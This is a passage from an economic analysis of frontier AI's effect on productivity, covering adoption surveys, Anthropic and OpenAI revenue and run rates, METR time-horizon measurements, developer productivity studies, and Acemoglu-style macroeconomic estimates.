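true productivity = (goods produced + unrecorded investment) / (recorded inputs + use of unrecorded assets)

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of a product a year. In years 2 and 3, it assigns 20 of them to redesign the work around a new technology. By year 4, those 40 worker-years have produced new skills and procedures worth as much each year as 10 additional workers. The technology also makes the whole firm 10% more productive, so the firm makes 110 × 1.10 = 121 units a year.

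| Year | Workers making the product | Workers on the redesign | Units made | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **2** | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| **3** | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| **4** | 100 | 0 | 121 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| **5** | 100 | 0 | 121 | 1.21 | 1.10 |

An outsider who counts only workers and units would see productivity fall by 20% and then jump by 51%. The true change is a single gain of 10%. The firm loses 40 units of output over years 2 and 3 and gains 42 over years 4 and 5, so even this successful project has only just made up for the lost output by the end of year 5.

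Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock prices to estimate firms' unrecorded assets. If investors value a company at much more than the cost of its recorded assets, the model treats part of the difference as investment in training, redesign and similar work. The researchers calculated that American total factor productivity was 11.3% higher than the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. They attributed most of the gap to software.

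This method works only if stock prices are roughly right. In a bubble, it would count some of the overpricing as valuable unrecorded assets, so the result cannot show that there is no bubble.

The correction also explains little of the slowdown after 2004. It rises from 11.3% to 15.9% over 13 years, which adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while labor productivity growth fell by about 1.5 points. The correction also raises productivity growth before 2004, so it narrows the difference between the two periods by less than 0.3 points, if at all.

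### Telling a slow success from a failure

If a technology can look useless for decades and then pay off, its supporters can excuse any failure by asking for more time. In year 3 of the example, the firm's figures would be the same if the redesign were worthless. A believer in expert systems in 1987 could have said that companies only needed to reorganize around them, and no national statistic would have disproved this. Solow objected to the same kind of reasoning when he complained about writers who announced a revolution and excused themselves from finding it in the data. Electricity is also a biased example, as the famous investment booms are, because people remember the successes.

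Supporters of electricity had evidence long before the 1920s, but it came from individual customers. Frank Sprague, a former employee of Edison, introduced the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower in 1885, and by late 1886, 250 of them were running in several American cities. Moulton Taylor got about as many orders for his Aerocar but built only six. In 1889 more than a quarter of the electric motor capacity in manufacturing was in printing and publishing, where clean and steady power was immediately worth paying for, whether or not customers believed that electricity would transform the economy.

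Factories that had bought electric equipment also went on to buy more, and electricity's share of factory power grew about fivefold in the decade after Crocker reported output gains of 20% to 30%. That growth supports his reports, which would be weak evidence alone because people who adopt a technology early, or sell it, tend to be enthusiastic. By contrast, hospitals did not adopt Stanford's MYCIN, even though it did very well in a test of its medical advice.

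Engineers could also say what was holding electricity back and how to fix it. In 1904 F. B. Duncan called for machine tools designed from the start to run on motors, and an observer could have checked later whether toolmakers were producing them. The planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project never found a comparable remedy for their machines' lack of everyday knowledge.

A rapid fall in price, on the other hand, would have been a poor test. Electricity prices did not fall rapidly for over 30 years, while computer prices did fall rapidly but productivity stayed flat. Even the better signs could not have been used to predict when the gains would come. Most of them were visible by 1904, about 15 years before manufacturing productivity began to grow rapidly.

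## How many people and firms use frontier AI, and what they pay

Electricity's supporters could point to repeat buyers of electric motors long before national productivity rose. Frontier AI has gained customers much faster. By August 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users and Google's Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment-research firm Sacra. The number of businesses using AI is less certain, because published figures for the United States alone range from about a fifth to more than half of businesses.

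### Four ways of counting users

The lowest figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau, whose *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) draws on a survey that covers about 1.2 million firms in rotation. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the results with the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The payments company Ramp can see which of its business customers pay AI providers by card or invoice. The share that do passed half in April, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*.

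| | What it measures | Whom it covers | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Business survey** | Use of AI in any business function in the past two weeks | US firms with employees | Dec. 2025–May 2026 | 17–20% |
| **Household survey** | Use of generative AI for work | US adults under 65 | Nov. 2025 | 41% |
| **Payment records** | Payments to an AI provider | One payments company's US customers | Apr. 2026 | Over 50% |
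| **Company's own count** | Active use within a week | ChatGPT users worldwide | Aug. 2026 | Over 1 billion |

Much of the difference between AI use among firms and among workers arises because large firms are more likely to use AI, and each counts as only one firm but employs many workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. In August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*.

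Workers can also use a chatbot without telling their employer. A manager may honestly answer no on the Census form while an employee drafts emails with ChatGPT on a phone.

The payment records have the opposite bias. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) notes that Ramp's customers tend to adopt technology early, though Ramp's data also miss workers who use free tools. The records show whether a firm pays for AI but not how much it uses it, so a $20 subscription counts as much as a $10 million contract.

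The wording of survey questions also affects estimates of AI use. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services," which could leave out an office that used it for bookkeeping. The Federal Reserve (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at around 9% in June 2025, under the old question. Poleg warns against attributing the later jump entirely to growth in AI use.

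User counts are the least comparable figures. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini appears in both companies' totals, and one person may have several accounts. A billion weekly users is also a stronger claim than a billion monthly users, because the monthly count includes people who opened the app only once that month.

The share of firms using AI has grown only moderately in 2026. According to TechInformed, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis put it at just over 21% in the second quarter, close to what firms had predicted six months earlier. In Ramp's data, the share of businesses paying for AI rose from nearly 47% in January to over 50% in April. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported slower growth in August, when 43.8% of businesses paid Anthropic, about a third of a percentage point more than in July.

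### Compared with the personal computer and the internet

In August 2025, not quite three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI at work or at home, according to the household survey by economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They compared this with two earlier technologies. Three years after IBM introduced its personal computer in 1981, 19.7% of people used one, and three years after the internet opened to commercial traffic in 1995, 30.1% used it.

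AI's lead over the personal computer is smaller at work, where about 37% of employees used AI in August 2025, compared with about 25% who used a personal computer in 1984. Employees spent less than 6% of their working hours using AI.

The comparison favors AI because the earlier technologies cost more to start using. IBM's cheapest personal computer sold for $1,565 without a monitor in 1981, over $5,000 in today's money. ChatGPT has a free version, and it spread quickly partly because it runs on phones and computers people already owned.

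The choice of starting date also affects the result. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT's model, in June 2020. If we count from then, generative AI took about five years to reach 55% of working-age adults. The internet reached about 44% of Americans in its first five years, so AI's lead would be much smaller.

### What customers pay

A Claude Pro subscription costs $20 a month, and heavier users can pay $100 or $200. Companies that build products on AI models usually pay by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes.

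Agents can raise the bill quickly because they reread files, run tests and check their own work. If an agent reads 5 million tokens and writes 200,000 while fixing a program, the task costs $24 before discounts for repeated text. A programmer who assigns ten such tasks a day would spend $52,800 over a year of 220 working days, 220 times what a Pro subscription costs for the year.

Anthropic's revenue reflects this difference. According to Sacra's summary of the company's stock-market filing, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026. Together they provided $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers paid an average of about $230, roughly the price of a year's Pro subscription.

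### How OpenAI and Anthropic calculate run rate

AI companies usually publicize their run rate, which is recent revenue multiplied up to a full year. In early 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI multiplied its revenue over four weeks by 13. Anthropic treated subscriptions separately, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*:

OpenAI's run rate = 13 × four weeks' revenue

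Anthropic's run rate = 13 × four weeks' usage revenue + 12 × one month's subscription revenue

OpenAI may have changed its method since then. In December, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) described a calculation that combines subscription income with a projection of usage over a year. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

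A fast-growing company's run rate can be far above its annual revenue. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was $4.6 billion. A run rate also extrapolates unusual spending over a full year. Willison (2026) relays an anonymous consultant's story, first reported by Axios, about a client that spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it had not set usage limits for its employees. If the story is true, that month's spending could have added about $6 billion to Anthropic's run rate, which was $47 billion at the time.

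OpenAI and Anthropic also count sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer bought $100 of OpenAI's services through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI counted only its 20% share, or $20. Anthropic counts the full $100 and records the cloud provider's share as a cost. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). If those providers kept 20% of these sales, subtracting their share would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 10%.

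Some published run rates have been wrong, or at least not comparable. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the company's annualized revenue at $50 billion, when earlier reports had implied about $70 billion.

### Revenue through November 2026

Booked revenue, the amount a company records in its accounts, is more reliable, and Anthropic had to disclose it before selling shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that the company booked $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. The table combines his figures with those in the amended filing. Some of the 2025 quarterly figures were calculated by subtraction.

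| Quarter | Anthropic's booked revenue | Growth from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| **Q1 2025** | $0.38 billion | |
| **Q2 2025** | $0.79 billion | 109% |
| **Q3 2025** | $1.38 billion | 76% |
| **Q4 2025** | $2.04 billion | 48% |
| **Q1 2026** | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| **Q2 2026** | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| **Q3 2026** | $16.96 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's booked revenue supports its reported run rates, which some commentators had doubted. Its quarterly revenue, multiplied by four to give an annual rate, was about $19 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $46 billion in the second and $68 billion in the third. The run rates reported during those quarters included $19 billion, $47 billion and $65 billion, respectively.

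Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, but only to the rate of late 2025. Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without those reductions, growth would have been about 52%, still far below 144%. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mainly blames competition, saying that OpenAI's models had improved and users disliked several of Anthropic's. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer.

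OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. Its audited 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relays reporting by the writer Ed Zitron that the Financial Times verified. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to $25 billion in early 2026 and over $40 billion in August 2026.

It then reached about $50 billion at the end of September and was still there at the end of November. Forlini, citing the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources, says this was about 20% below the company's plan, which implies a target of around $62 billion. The sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. The company says its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter and that advertising is growing rapidly.

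A billing error also gave most users too large a discount on GPT-6.2, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. The error cannot explain two months without growth, because OpenAI released the model on November 17 and announced the correction eight days later.

### Whether revenue can keep tripling

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an article for the research group Epoch AI, combines the two companies' run rates so that customers switching between them don't distort the trend. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August.

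You and Bye argue that revenue cannot triple every year for long without AI transforming the economy. They cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. The world economy produces about $120 trillion a year, 600 times as much. Six years of tripling would multiply AI revenue by 729, which would take it past the world economy's current output. If revenue only doubled each year, it would get there in a little over nine years.

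This is not a forecast, as You and Bye stress. The comparison is also rough, because a company's revenue includes what it pays to suppliers, while world output counts each product only once. But the argument shows that growth must slow within a few years unless AI takes over a very large part of the economy, though it cannot show when the slowdown will start.

Growth has slowed since August. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate was $80 billion at the end of October. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives about $130 billion, 24% more than in August. Revenue has to grow by about 32% a quarter to triple in a year, and at 24% a quarter it would grow about 2.4-fold. Growth for 2026 as a whole will still be very high, because the total had already more than quadrupled since the start of the year. One slower quarter does not establish a trend, especially as these figures leave out Google and other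 competitors that may have gained customers.

According to You and Bye, future revenue growth depends partly on whether it comes from better models or from diffusion, the spread of existing technology to more users and tasks. Growth from diffusion slows as fewer potential customers remain, while better models can keep raising revenue as long as they improve in ways customers will pay for.

New customers explain only part of the recent revenue growth. The share of American firms using AI rose by roughly a sixth between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, but the two companies' combined run rate had more than tripled by August, so existing customers must have been spending much more. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Its total revenue grew about 13-fold over the same period, so those customers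 probably account for roughly 70% of its current revenue.

Spending per customer could rise because firms pay for better models or because more of their employees use the old ones. The timing suggests that better models started the surge. In November 2025, Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that the share of businesses paying for AI was stuck at 45%, and said a technological advance might be needed to raise it. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 that month, coding agents improved greatly, and both adoption and revenue then rose. You and Bye compare this with the jump in OpenAI's revenue after it launched ChatGPT. That growth slowed to threefold the following year.

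Better models may not always lead customers to spend more. By August, Ramp reported that businesses were turning to cheaper models and that few had adopted Fable 5, then Anthropic's most expensive model. If a cheap model is good enough for most work, customers could benefit from further progress at the frontier without spending more.

### How dependable the demand is

Programming is the largest known source of demand, but its total share is unclear. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a revenue run rate of $14 billion, including $2.5 billion from its coding agent, Claude Code. Coding therefore makes up at least 18% of Anthropic's revenue, since other companies also sell coding tools that run on Claude. VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* cites a survey of 150 technical managers by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which put Anthropic's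 share of the 2025 market for AI-generated code at 42%, twice OpenAI's. Relying on coding makes Anthropic vulnerable if a competitor produces a better coding model.

Anthropic depends less on its largest customers than it did in 2025. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue that year. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding products that also offer competitors' models. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10%, and the five largest together provided about 25%.

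Some of these sales go to other AI companies, which can become competitors. Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2.5 model on a Chinese model that anyone can download. If a company like this pays Anthropic out of its own customers' fees, the demand is as reliable as those customers' payments, but a company that relies on investors' money may stop spending if investors stop funding it. The public figures do not show how much of the revenue comes from each source.

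Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this revenue to distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic would lose this revenue if it fully enforced its rules.

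Subsidized prices could make demand look stronger than it is. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* describes AI usage as still partly subsidized. That may be true of heavy users on fixed subscriptions, but it's less likely for Anthropic's customers as a whole, because the company's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times its total spending on computing, including what it spent to develop new models. OpenAI, which still loses billions of dollars a quarter, may be subsidizing its customers more heavily.

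Some customers think they are paying too much even at current prices. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, June 2026) described companies' "sticker shock" at their AI bills. It cited a survey by the consulting firm Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far."

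AI is still a very small expense for most large companies. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. In the third quarter, its products made up less than 0.1% of these customers' total expenses. They could afford to spend far more, but most could also switch to a competitor without much trouble. About 79% of the businesses in Ramp's data that paid OpenAI in January also paid Anthropic.

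Few customers have made long commitments. Usage charges, which customers can cut at any time, made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the end of September, its contracts guaranteed $13.8 billion in future revenue, less than its revenue for the previous three months.

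## What frontier AI can do and what it has added to output

AI companies will keep their customers only if the models do work worth paying for. The best models can now do some very difficult work. But the measured gains are smaller for a firm's output than for single tasks, and smaller still for the national economy.

### Results from 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely used measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

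AI has also solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Linear programming is the mathematics of finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from several warehouses. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in linear programming. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in the field, called them its two big open problems. One solution is an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other disproves a conjecture about how many edges separate two corners of a many-dimensional solid. Software already solves most practical linear programming problems quickly, so these results are better evidence of AI's ability than of its economic value.

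The value is clearer in GitHub's rewrite of the program that runs its Copilot coding agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code in the language Rust and took about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work, put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. At an assumed $250,000 per person per year, a team of ten would have cost $2.5 million to $5 million. Rewriting suits AI unusually well, though, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do.

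### What a time horizon measures

To find a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do anyone's daily job. The people METR timed had no more background knowledge of each task than a new hire would, and the tasks had clear instructions and answers a computer could check.

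The trend is more certain than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different treatments of how long the tasks take humans. But a systematic error in those human times could plausibly change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a reported time horizon of 27 hours could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

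A doubling also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth may have come from crossing this range, but growth has since continued far beyond it.

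Progress in programming may not carry over to other work. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require seeing and using a computer screen than for software tasks. Epoch AI found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models to produce more of the correct ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models in METR's November tests designed new AI evaluations, a task that calls for judgment, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful.

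Data from inside the AI companies support the same conclusion. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation from benchmarks, which implied that the best models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of almost 27 hours, with real work at OpenAI and Google. The comparison implies that the companies' own agents reached that success rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

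Both OpenAI figures fit a single METR-style curve, with k at about 0.57 and a time horizon of a little over two hours. On this curve, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so an agent that can do many long tasks still fails at some short ones. The comparison may be too harsh, because real requests can include tasks that nobody could complete, and Naam inferred the 27-hour figure from other test scores. But it would take a very large number of impossible requests to explain a gap this large.

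### Programmers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The trial was small, but it gives good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

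METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time to finish tasks with AI, and 47 new developers took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included a slowdown. METR does not trust these results because some developers refused to join rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some of their tasks for the same reason.

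This kind of selection can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI saves 90% of the time on a fifth of them and 4% on the rest. AI then saves about 21% of the total time. If the developer withholds that fifth from the trial, the trial measures a saving of only 4%. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but has only very weak evidence of how much.

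Company records avoid this problem but have others. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief had told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output meant pull requests, or proposed changes to a program. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

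The company got close to its target only in the tenth month. Developers produced about 12% more when they started using AI and kept improving as they used it more. Under the strictest controls, the gain was about 50% rather than 100%, because some of the increase may have had other causes. The additional pull requests were larger than before, and the share that developers later reversed did not rise. Most of the gains were in newer code, with almost none in old code. The company set no limits on AI spending, so He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for the industry.

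Reviewing the new code became the main difficulty. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and more and more reviewers approved changes without comment. Software took over much of the checking. The rate at which changes were reversed stayed stable, which is reassuring, but some damage, such as code that nobody understands, might take years to show up.

### From more code to more software

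In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. But according to MIT Sloan, the developers started only 50% more projects and released 30% more software. Quartz's report on the same study showed an even wider gap, with the latest tools increasing lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

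Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified formula with this elasticity, giving coding and human work equal weight, is:

releases = (½ × coding^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

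If coding, human work and releases all start at 1, raising coding to 2.8 raises releases to only 1.24. Even unlimited coding would raise them to just 1.26. But if coding rises to 2.8 and human work also becomes 20% more productive, releases rise to 1.47. Speeding up review and planning could therefore raise releases much more than further gains in coding.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same bottleneck in 300 million records of coding, assigned tasks and meetings from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and reviewers sent back more of the code.

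### Office work and the "95% of pilots fail" claim

Programming is the best case for AI so far, and measured gains in most other jobs are much smaller. *The real ROI of AI for knowledge work* (Sumi, 2026) describes a study by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces to payroll records. They found that chatbots saved about 2.8% of working hours, or roughly an hour a week, but saw no significant change in earnings or hours worked in any occupation. Workers received only 3% to 7% of the gain as higher pay, a raise of at most 0.2%.

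Payroll records are far more reliable than opinions, but they do not show whether people used the spare hour to produce more. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots could answer questions but rarely carry out a long task. They are good evidence that those chatbots had little effect within two years, but weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a more pessimistic figure. About 60% of organizations had considered a custom-built AI tool, 20% had tried one in a pilot and 5% had put one into use with a lasting effect on productivity or profit. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 managers at conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. Journalists and investors often cite the report as proof that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail,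 but the 95% refers to custom-built tools.

By those figures, the failure rate among organizations that ran a pilot was 75%. The sample was small and far from random, and 5% of 52 organizations is fewer than three. The same report found that about 40% of organizations had put general chatbots such as ChatGPT into use. It recommends AI agents as the remedy, and the project that published it develops technology for them. The 95% figure is therefore not a usable failure rate for AI, though it fits other evidence that companies found custom tools hard to introduce in early 2025.

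### National productivity

American productivity growth has improved, but economists disagree about why. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in January 2026 that nonfarm output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. Output per hour was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier, so a single quarter's growth is weak evidence of a trend.

In February Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the productivity J-curve, estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. The government had just revised job growth sharply downward, while output had kept rising. Brynjolfsson argued that companies were beginning to benefit from their earlier investments in AI. The same month, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, updated Solow's complaint, saying that AI was everywhere except in the incoming economic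 data.

Executives' reports support Slok's view. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, found that over 80% saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. Those surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Estimates based on workers' reports are somewhat higher. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated from their household survey that generative AI had raised American labor productivity by up to 1.3% between the release of ChatGPT and August 2025, or a little under half a percentage point a year. Brynjolfsson's figure for productivity growth in 2025 was about 1.3 percentage points above the earlier average, so AI could explain roughly a third of the improvement if workers judge their time savings correctly. METR's first trial suggests they may not. AI probably accounts for some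 of the faster growth, but these data are not enough to determine how much.

### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He started from a standard result in economics, that the gain to the economy is approximately

gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

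Earlier research suggested that AI could help with tasks making up 19.9% of the economy. Acemoglu assumed that using AI would be profitable for 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. Experiments with writers and customer-service workers suggested a labor saving of about 27%. Labor makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total cost saving was about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

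The table recalculates the gain with newer figures and with some larger assumptions. It keeps labor's share of costs the same throughout.

| | Share of tasks affected | Labor saved on those tasks | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acemoglu, 2024** | 4.6% | 27% | 0.7% |
| **Saving implied by 30% more software releases** | 4.6% | 23% | 0.6% |
| **Saving implied by twice as many pull requests** | 4.6% | 50% | 1.2% |
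| **American workers' reports, August 2025** | 7.3% | 22% | 0.9% |
| **AI used for every task in Acemoglu's 19.9%** | 19.9% | 27% | 2.9% |
| **AI used for half of all tasks** | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |

The share of tasks makes the biggest difference to Acemoglu's result because it could rise more than twentyfold. The labor saving cannot exceed 100%, so raising it alone would increase the result less than fourfold.

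Acemoglu's estimate of the share of work that AI would affect within ten years already looks too low. In August 2025, American workers used generative AI for 5.7% of their hours and said it saved them time equal to another 1.6%. Without AI, the affected work would have taken about 7.3% of hours, which is more than he expected after a decade. His figure of 23% came from a study of computer vision, where companies often had to build an expensive custom system for each task. That study was a poor guide to chatbots, which cost little to try on a new task. His estimate of the labor saving has held up much better, if output is measured by released software rather than code.

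Other economists using the same method had already got higher estimates. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) took their inputs from different studies and got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. Anthropic's researchers estimated in November 2025 that existing models could raise annual labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points over a decade. Their figure is probably too high because they relied on Claude's own estimates of the time it had saved in a sample of conversations and did not count the time people spend checking its answers.

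The formula also leaves out new products and faster research. Acemoglu did not expect AI to transform science within ten years. That was reasonable in 2024, but the mathematical results of 2026 make it much harder to defend.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow change. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word "normal" does not mean unimportant. They separate the invention of better models from the development of products, their adoption by firms and the reorganization of work around them. A breakthrough can speed up invention without speeding up the later stages.

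Organizations are one source of delay. Much of what employees know about customers, colleagues and old software is not written down, so a model cannot learn it from documents. The Danish results and the small gains in old code at He's company fit this argument. A firm may need to redesign jobs before it can use saved time, as factories did when they replaced their steam engines.

Liability can also limit how much AI adds to output. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. If a firm must answer for what an agent does, it will want a person to check the agent's work. If checking takes a third as long as doing the work, even a free and instant AI could at most triple that worker's output. Checking remains necessary even when agents are highly accurate, because an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time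 makes at least one mistake in about 18% of 20-step tasks.

Experience accumulates slowly where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from Epic meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before an independent study in 2021 found that it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes flagged cases the doctor already knew about. Waymo's history also supports their argument, since its cars needed many years of supervised driving before regulators and passengers would accept them.

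On this view, benchmarks exaggerate AI's effects because they contain the work that is easiest to specify and check. Kapoor was not surprised that models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

### Replies to the slow-diffusion argument

Software companies have reorganized much faster than factories did. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that the firm attributed to AI rose from almost nothing to about 90% in little more than a year, and the change required no new plant. This is strong evidence against a general rule that adoption takes decades, but it comes from an industry that understands AI, keeps its work in digital form and can usually undo mistakes.

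AI can also remove some of the obstacles. Old software often keeps firms from adopting new tools, and GitHub's rewrite suggests that replacing it is becoming much cheaper. Automated reviewers eased part of the bottleneck at He's company. If models become reliable enough to check other models, the need for human checking will limit firms less. Firms would still be liable for errors, but they could insure against them if errors were rare and predictable.

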